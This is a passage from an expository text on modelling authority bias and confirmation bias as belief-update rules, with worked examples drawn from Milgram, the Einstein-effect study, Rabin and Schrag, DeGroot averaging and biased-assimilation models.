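Someone modelling belief doesn't have to settle this dispute. An order belongs in the rule for how an agent acts, where it can add a penalty for refusing. It belongs in the rule for updating beliefs only to the extent that the agent treats it as evidence for a claim. Turning Milgram's 65 per cent obedience rate into a trust weight of 0.65 would be meaningless, because nobody knows how much of the obedience came from belief.

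### Believing what an authority says

To isolate belief, an experimenter has to vary only who makes a claim, and people must gain nothing by accepting it. Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues came close to this in *The Einstein effect* (2021), where they showed 10,195 people in 24 countries two passages of impressive-sounding nonsense. They credited one to a scientist, with a chalkboard in the background, and the other to a spiritual guru, with stars in the background, and randomised which passage went with which man. People rated the credibility of each passage on a seven-point scale.

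On average they rated the scientist's nonsense 0.70 points higher than the guru's, and the scientist scored higher in all 24 countries. Seventy-six per cent put the scientist's passage at or above the midpoint, compared with 55 per cent for the guru's. The researchers had instead predicted that religious people would favour the guru and that the preferences would cancel out overall. Religious people also favoured the scientist, though by a smaller margin. The gap shrank by 0.21 points for each standard deviation of religiosity, from roughly 0.9 for somebody one standard deviation less religious than average to 0.5 for somebody one standard deviation more religious.

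The two men differed in name, face and setting as well as profession, so some of the gap may reflect how they looked. The experiment also had no version without an author, so it can't show whether the scientist gained credit or the guru lost it. Hoogeveen and colleagues cite another study in which people found nonsense more profound when it was attributed to someone famous, such as Aristotle or the Dalai Lama, than when it was attributed to no one.

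If people had guessed the purpose and given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, the gap should have been smaller in the ratings of the first passage alone, which they gave before seeing the contrast. It was larger, at 0.83. An older survey had a similar result. It asked 117,191 people across 143 countries how much they trusted scientists and traditional healers, and scientists were trusted more in 140 of those countries.

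Most of the variation in the ratings was between people in the same country, so a model should give its agents different degrees of deference rather than one national or universal figure. People spent slightly longer reading the scientist's passage than the guru's, a median of 28.3 seconds compared with 27.0, though they remembered it no better. A formula in which authority makes the listener stop paying attention would not fit these results.

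The size of the effect is harder to transfer to a model, because a credibility rating is not a probability and the median rating was the midpoint of the scale, which raters may have used to mean "I can't tell". The 0.70 is good evidence that standing affects belief, but it isn't suitable for an update rule without adjustment.

Authority can also lead people to accept claims that contradict their existing views, which confirmation bias would otherwise protect. Hoogeveen and colleagues describe research in which evangelical Christians were more likely to accept statements that contradicted their opinions when the speaker was a religious leader of their own group than when the speaker was an outsider. In other cases the two biases reinforce each other. There is some evidence that people give more authority to financial advisers who confirm what they already think, so an adviser might gain later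 influence by agreeing with clients at first.

### When deference is a mistake

These results don't show that it is a mistake to trust scientists more than gurus. Hoogeveen and colleagues argue that when people can't judge a claim for themselves, they can reasonably either suspend judgement or rely on what they know about the source. Experts often earn their reputation by discovering things that sound absurd. For example, putting a virus into somebody to prevent disease sounds odd, and most people who accept vaccination do so because they trust the people who recommend it.

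Deference to a source is a bias only when the source's credited reliability exceeds its actual reliability. Credited reliability is how often the listener assumes the source is right on the kind of question at issue, and actual reliability is how often it is right. In a constructed example, a man starts with 0.5 confidence in a claim about a supplement and assumes that a doctor is right about supplements 95 times in 100. When she endorses the claim, his confidence rises to 0.95. If she is right only 75 times in 100, it should have risen to 0.75, and the excess is authority bias. If she is right 95 times in 100, then 0.95 is the correct level of confidence, and a sceptic who stopped at 0.75 would be making too little use of her knowledge.

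A listener can also assume that a source is right less than half the time. If the man assumed that the doctor was right only 40 times in 100, her praise would lower his belief from 0.5 to 0.4. Hoogeveen and colleagues mention a model of this kind, which may explain why strong conservatives who distrust science can become less convinced that humans are warming the planet after learning that scientists agree about it. These conservatives are following Bayes' rule, and any error they make is in how reliable they assume the scientists are.

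By this standard, the nonsense experiment shows deference without showing bias. It measured how much more credit the scientist received, but not how much he deserved. A reader who can recognise the passage as meaningless should give it no credit, whoever wrote it, but a reader who can't has only the source to go on.

Better evidence of bias comes from experiments that make a claim look more expert without adding any expertise. According to Hoogeveen and colleagues, irrelevant neuroscience and nonsensical equations have both made people think better of the claims or explanations that contained them. A nonsensical equation can't make its author more reliable, so it gives people no good reason to trust the claim more. The effects appeared only in people with little training in the subject, and replications suggest that a picture of a brain alone doesn't produce them.

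Philosophers have long disagreed about when an appeal to authority is sound. John Locke named it the *argumentum ad verecundiam*, the argument from modesty, because it works on the listener's fear of seeming disrespectful. His description fits the businessman at the shock generator better than a patient who trusts her surgeon. Those who call the appeal a fallacy point out that authorities can be wrong, so their word proves nothing. Others treat it as an argument about probability, in which an expert's claim about her field is likely to be true, at least if both sides of a discussion accept her as reliable on the point.

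Framing the question in terms of reliability removes much of this disagreement. A signal with an accuracy below 1 proves nothing, but a listener can still learn from it. It is harder for a lay person to find out how reliable somebody actually is. Hoogeveen and colleagues cite research showing that both children and adults consider a speaker's past record, signs of goodwill, and how plausible the claim sounds. These are sensible things to consider, but each can mislead. A record may come from a different field, so the doctor who sells the supplement may be excellent at diagnosing pneumonia but useless at judging her own product. During the Covid-19 pandemic the White House adviser Scott Atlas, a radiologist, told the public, "You're supposed to believe the science, and I'm telling you the science." Infectious disease experts and former colleagues at Stanford accused him of misrepresenting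 it.

The history of the human chromosome count shows how sound deference can turn into bias. In 1923 the American zoologist Theophilus Painter announced that humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. The correct number is 23, but biologists repeated his figure until the 1950s, and some textbooks printed it beside photographs that showed 23 pairs. A student in 1924 who had never used a microscope was right to trust a leading zoologist, but a textbook author with a clear photograph had better evidence and gave it too little weight.

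Painter's standing also affected what other scientists saw. Researchers who expected to count 24 pairs nearly always did, and some who got a different number adjusted or discarded their data. Anyone who took their counts as independent support for Painter was counting his opinion several times. The teacher marking the muddled exam answer made the same mistake, except that here the prior belief came from someone else. A manipulator with enough standing could therefore persuade only one or two people and still appear to have many independent witnesses.

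### Taking advice from people and machines

Experiments on advice-taking measure deference more directly than credibility ratings do. A participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. The weight on the advice is

weight = (final answer − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

In a constructed example, the man guesses that the supplement will give him 10 extra minutes of sleep a night. The doctor says 50, and he settles on 22. He has moved 12 of the 40 minutes between his guess and the doctor's, so he gives the doctor's estimate a weight of 0.3. This is the trust weight from DeGroot's averaging rule, measured in a single step.

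Whether 0.3 is too much depends on how accurate the two of them are. If their errors are unrelated and neither leans consistently high or low, the weight that gives the most accurate average is

best weight = (own error)² / [(own error)² + (adviser's error)²],

where "error" means the typical size of a miss. Two equally good judges should each get 0.5. If the doctor's typical error is half the man's, she should get 4/5, or 0.8, and his 0.3 is far too little. If she says 50 to every customer regardless of what the product does, the formula no longer applies, and the right weight is 0.

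People in experiments of this kind often give an adviser too little weight and stay too close to their first guess. A model that assumes people always defer too much would therefore be wrong about many ordinary exchanges. The same person can underrate a well-informed stranger and overrate a man in a white coat. It is safer to let the model include people who rate a source as more or less reliable than it is, and to use the term authority bias only when they rate it too highly.

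People may also change how much weight they give a source after they receive its message. In what psychologists call the sleeper effect, a message from a discredited source becomes more persuasive over time, for instance because people remember the claim but forget who made it. Suppose the man reads an anonymous advertisement, assumes it is no more accurate than a coin toss, and keeps his belief at 0.5. If a month later he remembers its claim as something a friend told him, and credits his friends with an accuracy of 0.75, his belief rises to 0.75 without any new evidence. A model can represent this only if it stores the source separately from the claim, so that he can forget the source and still remember the claim.

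The same standard applies when the adviser is a machine. Automation bias is over-reliance on automated advice, as when a driver follows a navigation system down a road he can see is closed. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, as when he never follows the system again after one wrong turn, even though it finds better routes than he does. A modeller should not assume that people always make one of these errors. A chatbot can be more reliable than its user on one kind of question and less reliable on another, so a user who trusts it equally on both will defer too much on one and too little on the other. For each kind of question, a modeller should separately set how reliable the chatbot is and how reliable the user thinks it is.

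| Response to an authority | Best evidence | What a formula for it must reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying an order | Milgram: 26 of 40 went to the highest shock, many while objecting | The action changes and the belief may not; the order is a cost of refusing and stays out of the update rule |
| Taking an order or assurance as evidence | Milgram: the assurance that the shocks did no permanent damage | Belief changes only as far as the agent thinks the authority would have said something else had the facts been different |
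| Believing a claim because of who makes it | Hoogeveen and colleagues: nonsense rated 0.70 points higher from a scientist than from a guru | Credited reliability depends on standing and varies widely between people; it is a bias only where it exceeds actual reliability |
| Giving credit for the trappings of expertise | Irrelevant neuroscience and nonsensical equations, in research that Hoogeveen and colleagues cite | Credited reliability rises while actual reliability stays the same, mostly in people without training |
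| Weighing advice from a person or a machine | Experiments that compare estimates before and after advice | A weight that can be too low as well as too high, set separately for each kind of question |

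## Writing confirmation bias as an update rule

An update rule calculates an agent's next belief from its present belief and a new message. Confirmation bias can enter this calculation in several ways. The agent may misread a contrary signal, give less weight to opinions far from its own, weigh evidence by how well it fits its present view, or choose which evidence to see. Modellers have written rules for all of these. Some rules only delay the agent in reaching the truth, while others can keep it wrong forever, so a model's predictions about a manipulator depend largely on which rule it uses.

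### Misreading contrary signals

Rabin and Schrag keep Bayes' rule but let the agent misread its evidence. The agent starts by assigning probability 0.5 to each of two hypotheses, then receives an infinite sequence of independent signals, each with accuracy θ. While exactly undecided, it reads every signal correctly. Once it leans one way, it still reads supporting signals correctly, but it misreads each contrary signal as supporting with probability q, the misreading rate. The agent doesn't know this and applies Bayes' rule to the signals as it perceives them. With q = 0 it is an ordinary Bayesian, and with q = 1 it permanently favours whichever hypothesis the first signal supports.

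Suppose the supplement does nothing, but the man has come to think that it works. He can perceive a favourable signal in two ways. With probability 1 − θ the signal really is favourable, by bad luck. With probability θ it is unfavourable, and he then misreads it with probability q. Adding the two gives

chance of perceiving support for a false belief = (1 − θ) + qθ.

If his belief is true, the same reasoning gives θ + q(1 − θ).

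Every perceived signal moves his log-odds up or down by the same amount, so a false belief grows stronger on average only if he perceives support for it more than half the time:

(1 − θ) + qθ > 1/2, which rearranges to q > 1 − 1/(2θ).

Below that threshold, any false belief eventually wears off and he returns to 0.5. He may then form another false belief, but a true belief always strengthens on average, so he eventually settles on the truth for good. Above the threshold, a false belief also strengthens on average. He may still abandon it after a run of bad nights, but there is some chance that he never will.

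With θ = 0.75 the threshold is 1 − 1/1.5, or about 0.33. Rabin and Schrag work out the case of q = 0.5, where a man perceives support for his belief 62.5 per cent of the time if it is false and 87.5 per cent of the time if it is true. A standard result about random walks is that if each step goes up with probability y, and y is more than a half, the chance of ever reaching one step below the start is (1 − y)/y. A man who is one signal into the false belief therefore returns to a belief of 0.5 with probability 0.375/0.625 = 0.6, and a man who is one signal into the true belief returns with probability 0.125/0.875 = 1/7.

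Let W be the chance that he ends up certain of the falsehood. His first signal misleads him a quarter of the time. After that he either never comes back (probability 0.4) or returns to 0.5 and starts again (0.6). If his first signal was correct, he starts again only one time in seven. So

W = 0.25 × (0.4 + 0.6W) + 0.75 × (1/7) × W,

and W = 7/52, or about 13 per cent. In the other 87 per cent of cases he ends up certain of the truth. An unbiased man with the same evidence would get there every time.

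Weak evidence makes the same bias much more dangerous. At q = 0.5, the chance of permanent error rises from 2 per cent to 34 per cent when signal accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The same drop in accuracy lowers the threshold for q from 0.44 to 0.17. A bias that does little harm to somebody who reads thermometers would seriously mislead somebody who judges supplements by how rested he feels. An agent who already leans the wrong way is even more likely to end up permanently wrong, which gives a manipulator a reason to influence him before the signals begin.

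Misreading also distorts beliefs long before they settle. Rabin and Schrag imagine an observer who knows about the agent's bias and how many signals of each kind it has perceived, but not their order. The observer should always be less confident than the agent, and should sometimes favour the opposite conclusion. With θ = 0.75 and q = 0.95, an agent who has perceived four favourable signals and three unfavourable ones puts the odds at 3 to 1 in favour, but the correct odds are 0.63 to 1. Once the agent leans towards the claim, it reads nearly every signal as favourable, so its favourable readings carry little information, while any unfavourable reading must be genuine.

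Such a mixed record is rare when the misreading rate is this high. Rabin and Schrag put the chance that the agent is more likely to be wrong than right after seven signals at just over 0.5 per cent. But with weaker evidence and a milder bias (θ = 0.6, q = 0.5), the chance is about 27 per cent after 50 signals. The agent is generally overconfident, but one that has only just changed sides is likely to be underconfident, because it spent most of its history misreading evidence for its current view as evidence against it.

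The psychology of one-sided interpretation suggests that people distort ambiguous evidence much more than clear evidence, but the basic model applies q to every contrary signal. *Confirmation Bias in Social Networks* (2022) adapts the idea by allowing signals to be for, against or ambiguous. Agents need to interpret only the ambiguous ones, and a separate parameter sets how strong each agent's bias is.

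The two versions can lead to the same formula. In a constructed example, a share u of the man's nights are too unclear to classify. He counts these in favour of whatever he currently believes, or ignores them if he is undecided, and he reads the clear nights correctly. His chance of perceiving support for a false belief is then u + (1 − u)(1 − θ) = (1 − θ) + uθ, which is Rabin and Schrag's formula with u in place of q. A misreading rate can therefore depend on the evidence as well as the person. With θ = 0.75, a seller could take the man past the threshold by making more than a third of his evidence vague.

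With θ = 0.75, a contrary signal lowers log-odds by 1.10 if the agent reads it correctly and raises them by 1.10 if the agent misreads it, so the average fall is (1 − 2q) × 1.10. If q were above 0.5, contrary evidence would strengthen beliefs on average. Wood and Porter could not find this backfire effect, which suggests that q is below 0.5. If q is between 0.33 and 0.5, contrary evidence still moves people in the right direction on average, but some of them will be wrong forever. At q = 0.4, for example, a contrary signal lowers log-odds by 0.22 on average, while a supporting one raises them by 1.10.

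Even that range doesn't fit Guess and Coppock's participants. Reports that contradicted their views moved them at least as far as reports that supported them. No value of q above 0 produces that result, although the limits of the rating scale may explain part of it. Misreading is a better model of private, ambiguous experience, such as nights of sleep, than of reports that state their conclusions.

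Rabin and Schrag simplify their model by holding q constant, though they think it would be reasonable to expect more misreading from an agent with more extreme beliefs. They conjecture that letting q vary in this way would not change the qualitative results. They also assume that agents mistake contrary evidence for support. People may instead overlook such evidence, but Rabin and Schrag say that a model of overlooking would give the same qualitative results.

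The numbers would differ a good deal, however, because an agent that overlooks a contrary signal keeps its current belief instead of moving the wrong way. Its false belief strengthens on average only if 1 − θ exceeds θ(1 − q), which requires q > 2 − 1/θ. This is double the threshold for misreading. At θ = 0.75, an agent has to overlook more than two thirds of the contrary evidence before permanent error becomes possible. With q = 0.5, an agent that misreads contrary signals goes permanently wrong 13 per cent of the time, while one that overlooks them never does. A modeller therefore needs to know whether the agent misreads contrary evidence or overlooks it, as well as how often.

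Another simplification is that the agent never reinterprets old evidence. The economist Roger Lagunoff pointed out to Rabin and Schrag that someone who changes his mind may decide that past evidence had supported his new view all along. Rabin and Schrag doubted that people do this fully, but had found no psychological evidence either way. If people do, agents in the model who had recently changed their minds would no longer be underconfident, and the model's predictions of overconfidence would be stronger.

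Nishi and Masuda (2013), in *A collective opinion formation model under Bayesian updating and confirmation bias*, modelled two such agents whose only evidence was each other's signals. They found that the same threshold, 1 − 1/(2θ), separates eventual agreement from possible lasting disagreement.

### Discounting distant opinions

Much of what people hear is somebody else's opinion, with no signal of known accuracy attached. Here modellers usually start from DeGroot's averaging rule, in which Alvim and colleagues replace the disagreement x with a bias function. Their function for confirmation bias is

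conf(x) = x(1 + δ − |x|)/(1 + δ),

where δ is a very small positive number and |x| is the size of the disagreement, ignoring its sign. With δ close to 0, this is almost x(1 − |x|). The pull on the agent grows with disagreement up to about 0.5 and then shrinks. The table compares it with plain averaging and with a rule that ignores any opinion more than 0.4 away. The agent's actual movement is the pull times the trust weight.

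| Disagreement | Pull under plain averaging | Pull under conf, δ near 0 | Pull with a cut-off at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0 |

Suppose the man's belief is 0.9 and he gives each of his friends a trust weight of 0.3. Under conf, a friend at 0.1, who is almost sure the supplement is useless, lowers the man's belief to 0.852, while a mildly sceptical friend at 0.4 lowers it to 0.825. Under plain averaging, the first friend would have had the larger effect.

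Without the constant δ, an agent at 0 would not move at all towards a source at 1, and the two could disagree forever. Alvim and colleagues set δ to 0.0001 in their simulations. This keeps the function inside a region they call receptive but resistant, where an agent always moves towards the other opinion, but by less than it would under plain averaging. Whether a whole network eventually agrees can depend on the function staying in this region.

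For a single listener, conf delays persuasion but doesn't prevent it. If the friend at 0.1 keeps repeating the same opinion, the man's opinion drops from 0.9 to about 0.26 in ten rounds, compared with 0.12 under plain averaging. With enough rounds it gets arbitrarily close to 0.1, so a persistent critic or salesman can eventually persuade an agent with this bias.

The function also measures only the distance between opinions, not which side they are on. A man at 0.6 is pulled as strongly by a source at 0.9, who shares his view but holds it more firmly, as by a source at 0.3, who thinks he is wrong. He also always ends up between his old opinion and the source's, so hearing mixed opinions cannot push him to a position more extreme than all of them. The function therefore captures only part of what psychologists study as one-sided interpretation.

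Bounded confidence is a cruder version of the same idea. An agent averages its opinion as usual with any others that lie within a fixed distance of it and ignores the rest. Sobkowicz (2018), in *Opinion Dynamics Model Based on Cognitive Biases of Complex Agents*, lists versions by Deffuant and colleagues and by Hegselmann and Krause among the established models of opinion change. *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, which builds on this approach, explicitly assumes that people with very distant opinions exchange no information and so do not influence each other.

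This rule can easily produce permanent error. With a cut-off of 0.4, a man whose opinion is 0.9 learns nothing from anyone below 0.5, however many of them there are or how often they speak. The rule is also implausibly abrupt, since it gives full weight to an opinion 0.39 away and none to one 0.41 away. A critic could easily get round it by opening at 0.55 and lowering her stated opinion as the man followed her, leading him all the way to 0.1. Conf gives a patient persuader a similar advantage without the abrupt cut-off.

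Allahverdyan and Galstyan (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, derive their update rule from a list of requirements. A persuader should have no effect on a listener who already holds exactly the same opinion, or on one whose opinion has no overlap with the persuader's. A possibility that the listener has ruled out completely must stay ruled out. The paper cites social psychology experiments which found that people are little moved by opinions very close to or very far from their own.

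The rule has two steps. The listener averages the two opinions, and then pulls the average back towards the original opinion. Writing p for the listener's probability of some outcome, r for the persuader's and *a* for the trust weight, the new probability is proportional to

√( p × [(1 − a)p + ar] ),

and the listener rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Multiplying by p in the second step keeps unlikely outcomes unlikely. Allahverdyan and Galstyan relate it to "trimming", a habit of neglecting the parts of someone's advice that stray too far from a reference point, which here is the listener's own opinion.

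In a constructed example, the man is sure that the supplement gives him either 20 or 30 extra minutes of sleep, and thinks the two equally likely. His trust weight is 0.5. A friend who is certain that the answer is 20 shifts his probabilities to 0.63 for 20 minutes and 0.37 for 30. A friend who is certain that the supplement does nothing disagrees with him more, but leaves his probabilities at 0.5 each.

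On a yes-or-no claim, distance doesn't weaken persuasion under this rule unless the listener is already certain. If the man's probability that the supplement works is 0.9, a source at 0.6 lowers it by 0.06, one at 0.4 by 0.10 and one at 0.1 by 0.15. More distant sources always have a larger effect because two opinions about a single claim overlap unless one is at 0 or 1. The rule therefore suits opinions about quantities, such as minutes of sleep, but conf is better for yes-or-no questions where distance is meant to weaken persuasion.

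Allahverdyan and Galstyan also found that repeated persuasion need not bring diminishing returns. If the man starts at 0.99 and a source at 0.1 speaks twice, the first message lowers his belief by 0.07 and the second by 0.15. The first message mainly makes him easier to move. Conf behaves the same way when the disagreement is large, because the pull rises as the gap shrinks towards 0.5. If people behave like this, an experiment with one message would underestimate what a campaign could do.

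Allahverdyan and Galstyan's case against using Bayes' rule for persuasion is less convincing. They object that a Bayesian who hears the same opinion repeatedly will become certain when he should approach the persuader's opinion, and will change his mind even when the persuader already agrees with him. The first objection holds only if the Bayesian mistakes each repetition for new evidence, and the second fails when the two people formed their opinions from separate evidence. The objections do apply when the persuader offers only an opinion, which is the situation they set out to model.

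### Weighing evidence by one's present view

Lord, Ross and Lepper used the term biased assimilation for accepting congenial evidence at face value while scrutinising the rest. *Opinion dynamics with backfire effect and biased assimilation* treats it as another name for confirmation bias. The standard formula comes from Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2013), in *Biased assimilation, homophily, and the dynamics of polarization*. Their agent sorts what it hears into support for the claim and opposition to it, and multiplies the support by p^b and the opposition by (1 − p)^b, where p is its present belief and b is the strength of its bias. For a single agent whose sources have a fixed average opinion m, and who gives its own opinion a weight w, the rule is

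new p = [wp + p^b m] / [w + p^b m + (1 − p)^b (1 − m)].

At b = 0, both multipliers are 1 and the rule is DeGroot's averaging. Someone whose belief is 0.8 weights support four times as heavily as opposition at b = 1, and sixteen times as heavily at b = 2.

Dandekar and colleagues also describe the rule with coloured balls. An agent's opinion is the share of red balls in its urn, and the rest are blue. Under plain averaging, the agent looks at a ball from a neighbour's urn, adds one of the same colour to its own and throws out a ball at random. With b = 1, it also draws a ball from its own urn and makes the swap only if the two colours match. An agent whose urn is mostly red rarely draws a blue ball to match a neighbour's, so it seldom adds a blue one.

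What happens in the long run depends on whether b is above or below 1, and on a belief that Dandekar and colleagues call the polarization threshold:

threshold = m^(1/(1−b)) / [m^(1/(1−b)) + (1 − m)^(1/(1−b))].

If b is below 1, the agent moves to this value from any starting point other than complete certainty. If b is above 1, the agent moves away from this value, rising to 1 from above it and falling to 0 from below it. The weight w affects only how long this takes.

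Suppose the man's sources are sceptical on average, with m = 0.3. At b = 2 the threshold is 0.7. If he starts at 0.8, he becomes certain that the supplement works, although most of what he hears is against it. If he starts at 0.6, he becomes certain that it doesn't. At b = 0.5 he ends at about 0.16 wherever he started, which makes him more sceptical than his sources. A small difference in starting belief can therefore change what a strongly biased agent ends up believing, but it doesn't affect where a mildly biased agent ends up.

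The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) distinguishes this mechanism from bounded confidence, which applies a cut-off to the distance between two opinions. Under the exponent rule, bias depends on how far the listener leans to one side, so an agent at exactly 0.5 weighs both sides equally.

Dandekar and colleagues present the case where b is above 1 as a mathematical version of Lord's experiment on capital punishment. But the polarisation in that experiment appeared only in participants' own reports of how far their views had moved, which is a weak basis for assuming that b exceeds 1.

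Guess and Coppock's one-sided reports allow a rough check on b. For a supporter at 0.8 with w = 1, a single wholly unfavourable message lowers belief by 0.13 at b = 1, and a wholly favourable one raises it by 0.09. At b = 2, the figures are 0.03 and 0.08. The contrary message had the larger effect in the experiment, and of these two values only b = 1 reproduces that. The experiment's rating scale differs from the model's belief scale, so this comparison can't fix a value for b, but it counts against a large one.

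Sobkowicz instead models an agent that holds a distribution of belief over possible positions and uses it to filter incoming evidence. The agent multiplies the evidence by a filter before applying a version of Bayes' rule. The filter is a mixture of the agent's current belief, with weight f, and a flat function that changes nothing, with weight 1 − f. At f = 1, the agent counts its current belief twice, which is the mistake the teacher made with the muddled exam answer.

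Sobkowicz simulated three groups of 1,000 agents, with beliefs on a scale from −1 to 1 and a source of roughly true information centred on 0.6. With f = 1, every agent's belief narrowed to a point in fewer than ten steps, and the groups stayed almost where they began. At f = 0.2, the group furthest from the truth moved somewhat. The groups came close to agreeing only when f was about 0.02 or less. The furthest group moved towards the truth more easily when agents had imperfect memory, meaning that they regained some of their original uncertainty between messages.

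These agents become certain without becoming extreme, since an agent that starts with a moderate view becomes fixed there. Under Dandekar's rule with b above 1, the same agent would drift to 0 or 1. Surveys that record how strongly people agree with a claim, but not how sure they are, could miss Sobkowicz's kind of bias altogether.

### Choosing which evidence to see

Allahverdyan and Galstyan distinguish biased acquisition of information from biased assimilation, and model only assimilation. A rule for biased acquisition sets the probability that the next item the agent sees fits the agent's opinion. *A Hybrid Opinion Formation and Polarization Model* applies such a rule to conversations. If a share ρ of the population agrees with the agent, the agent meets a like-minded person with probability ρ + k, up to a maximum of 1, where k is the strength of the bias. An agent with no opinion is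 equally likely to meet anyone.

Alternatively, a model can fix the proportion directly, so that the agent picks a congenial item, say, two times in three, whatever the mix of available items. When half the available items support each side, a boost of k = 0.17 gives the same two-to-one preference, so an experiment that offers a balanced choice can't distinguish the two versions, even though they lead to opposite conclusions over many items.

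Suppose again that the supplement does nothing and that each review is right three times in four, so a quarter of reviews are favourable. The man believes in the supplement and treats each review he reads as an independent verdict. With a boost of 0.17, 42 per cent of the reviews he reads are favourable. Because this is less than half, his false belief fades. With a fixed two-to-one preference, the share is 67 per cent, and his log-odds rise by an average of 0.37 per review.

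In that second version the reviews give him no information, because the mix he reads depends only on what he already believes. If he starts undecided and reads his first review without choosing it, the chance that he ends up certain of the falsehood is exactly 25 per cent. That is the chance that the first review was wrong, so the later reviews don't make him any more accurate. Any fixed preference above one half gives the same figure. It is nearly twice the rate of permanent error for Rabin and Schrag's misreader at q = 0.5, even though this man reads every review correctly.

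His mistake is forgetting that he chose them, so a search rule produces a bias only when combined with an update rule that doesn't correct for the selection. Wason's students are the extreme case, with a proportion of 1, because their questions were bound to get a yes.

A recommendation system can make the choice instead of the agent, and the arithmetic is the same. *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization* models a system that favours matching like-minded people, and finds that agreement becomes slower and groups more fragmented. *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence* examines agents who exchange arguments and never push each other away. According to its theory, such a group can split into two opposed camps only if its members prefer to talk to people like themselves. A modeller who sees one-sided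 reading should therefore check whether the reader or a system selected the material before attributing it to the reader's bias.

### Choosing a rule

The choice of rule depends on the process being modelled. If people receive separate pieces of evidence that they have to interpret, such as test results or nights of sleep, the misreading rule is the natural choice, preferably with q depending on how ambiguous the evidence is. If they hear other people's opinions, one of the distance rules will work. The exponent rule suits people who weigh a body of mixed evidence in light of a view they already hold, and a search rule suits people who choose what to read.

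The available data may then rule out the first choice. To estimate q directly, an experimenter has to know what each item showed and ask participants what they thought it showed. Data on beliefs alone are not enough, because different biases can have the same average effect on beliefs. Someone who misreads half the contrary signals when θ = 0.75 perceives 62.5 per cent support for a false belief, and so does someone who reads everything correctly but picks favourable items 62.5 per cent of the time. Their log-odds rise at the same average rate, and the experimenter can distinguish them only with a record of what each person opened.

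Testing a distance rule requires rating people's beliefs before and after they hear an opinion, and some of the opinions must be far from their own. At a disagreement of 0.1, plain averaging gives a pull of 0.10 and conf gives 0.09, a difference that ordinary noise would hide. At 0.8, the pulls are 0.80 and 0.16. Estimating b requires people with different starting beliefs who all see the same mixed evidence. If b is below 1, their beliefs should converge, and if it is above 1, people on either side of the threshold should move apart. The experimenter has to measure beliefs before and after people see the evidence, because asking them how far they have moved has the same problem as Lord's experiment.

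Long series of messages are the most useful data and the hardest to get. After one contrary message, someone who follows conf and someone who follows the exponent rule with b = 2 may both have moved slightly in the right direction. After two hundred, the first person will have changed their mind, while the second may be certain of their original belief.

Modelling one person may require several of these rules at once. The man with the supplement interprets his own nights, listens to his friends and chooses his own reviews, so a full model of him would need at least three bias parameters, which we could not estimate separately from a record of his beliefs. Rabin and Schrag add one bias at a time to an otherwise rational agent to isolate its effects. A first model of a manipulator should probably do the same, starting with whichever process the manipulator can influence. The doctor can influence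 which reviews the man finds, but not how he sleeps.

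## Writing authority bias as an update rule

Most update rules contain a number for how much a source counts, so the simplest way to model authority bias is to make that number too large. In an averaging rule, the number is the trust weight. In Bayes' rule, it is the reliability the listener assigns to the source. Inflating it affects the two rules differently. In a more detailed model, the listener revises the number as messages arrive, so a source can gain credibility simply by agreeing with him.

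### A larger trust weight

In a constructed example, the man with the supplement gives his own opinion a weight of 0.4, the doctor 0.3 and each of three friends 0.1. The doctor always states 0.9 and the friends always state 0.2. Wherever he starts, repeated averaging takes him to

(0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.55.

If the doctor's title raises her weight to 0.45 and leaves each friend with 0.05, he ends at 0.725 instead. Whether the extra weight is a bias depends on how accurate she is compared with the friends.

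The weight affects his long-run belief only because other people are pulling him the other way. If he hears only the doctor, his belief approaches 0.9 with any positive weight, and a larger weight gets it there sooner. Ten messages close about 10 per cent of the gap between his belief and hers at a weight of 0.01, and 97 per cent at 0.3. He never becomes more convinced than she is, so this rule cannot model a follower who becomes more extreme than the authority.

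### The sign function

Alvim and colleagues represent authority bias with a bias function that ignores the size of the disagreement. Writing x for the authority's opinion minus the follower's,

fan(x) = 1 if x is positive, −1 if x is negative, and 0 if x is 0.

The follower moves by the trust weight times this value, but stops at 0 or 1 if the step would take him further. Unless he is stopped this way, a disagreement of 0.01 therefore moves him as far as a disagreement of 0.9.

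Suppose a follower starts at 0.5 with a trust weight of 0.3. If his leader is at 1, he moves to 0.8, then to 1, and stays there. If she is at 0.6, he still moves by 0.3 and overshoots to 0.8. He is now above her, so the next step takes him back to 0.5, and he alternates between 0.5 and 0.8 for as long as she holds her view. With a trust weight of 1, he would swing between 0 and 1. Plain averaging can't overshoot, because the step is never larger than the disagreement. In one of Alvim and colleagues' simulations, an agent loops in this way because the source it reveres never settles at either extreme.

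Alvim and colleagues call this "die-hard fanaticism", which is a fair description of someone who follows an extreme leader but a poor one of a patient. Some disciples do outdo their teachers, but it is hard to think of one who responds to a teacher's moderation by jumping to the opposite side of her. In ordinary deference, a small difference of opinion leads to a small adjustment, and people in advice experiments often move less than they should. A modeller who wants a follower to convert quickly without the loop can limit each step to the size of the disagreement. The follower in the example would then go from 0.5 to 0.6 and stay there, though he could no longer outdo his leader.

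### Inflated reliability

Under both of those rules, the follower responds to an opinion without estimating how strong it is as evidence. To use Bayes' rule he has to make that estimate, and authority bias then consists of getting it wrong. In another constructed example, a source is right 60 per cent of the time, but the listener thinks it is right 90 per cent of the time. Each assertion should multiply his odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, but he multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9. After three independent assertions, a listener who began at 0.5 should have odds of 1.5³, or 3.4 to 1, which is a belief of 0.77. Instead, his odds are 9³, or 729 to 1, which is a belief of 0.999.

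Each assertion adds 2.20 to the man's log-odds when it should add 0.41, so he gives it about 5.4 times the weight it should have. Of every 100 people who hear three such assertions in agreement, 23 have been told something false and are 99.9 per cent sure of it. The inflation also makes the man's own experience count for less by comparison. If one bad night is evidence of accuracy 0.6, he needs six of them to outweigh a single message from the doctor.

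This overconfidence need not last. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, note that people who misjudge the quality of their evidence still reach the truth eventually if they correctly identify which side each piece supports and the pieces are independent. The listener in the example meets both conditions. His log-odds move towards the truth by an average of 0.2 × 2.20 = 0.44 per assertion, although he may be very sure of a falsehood before then.

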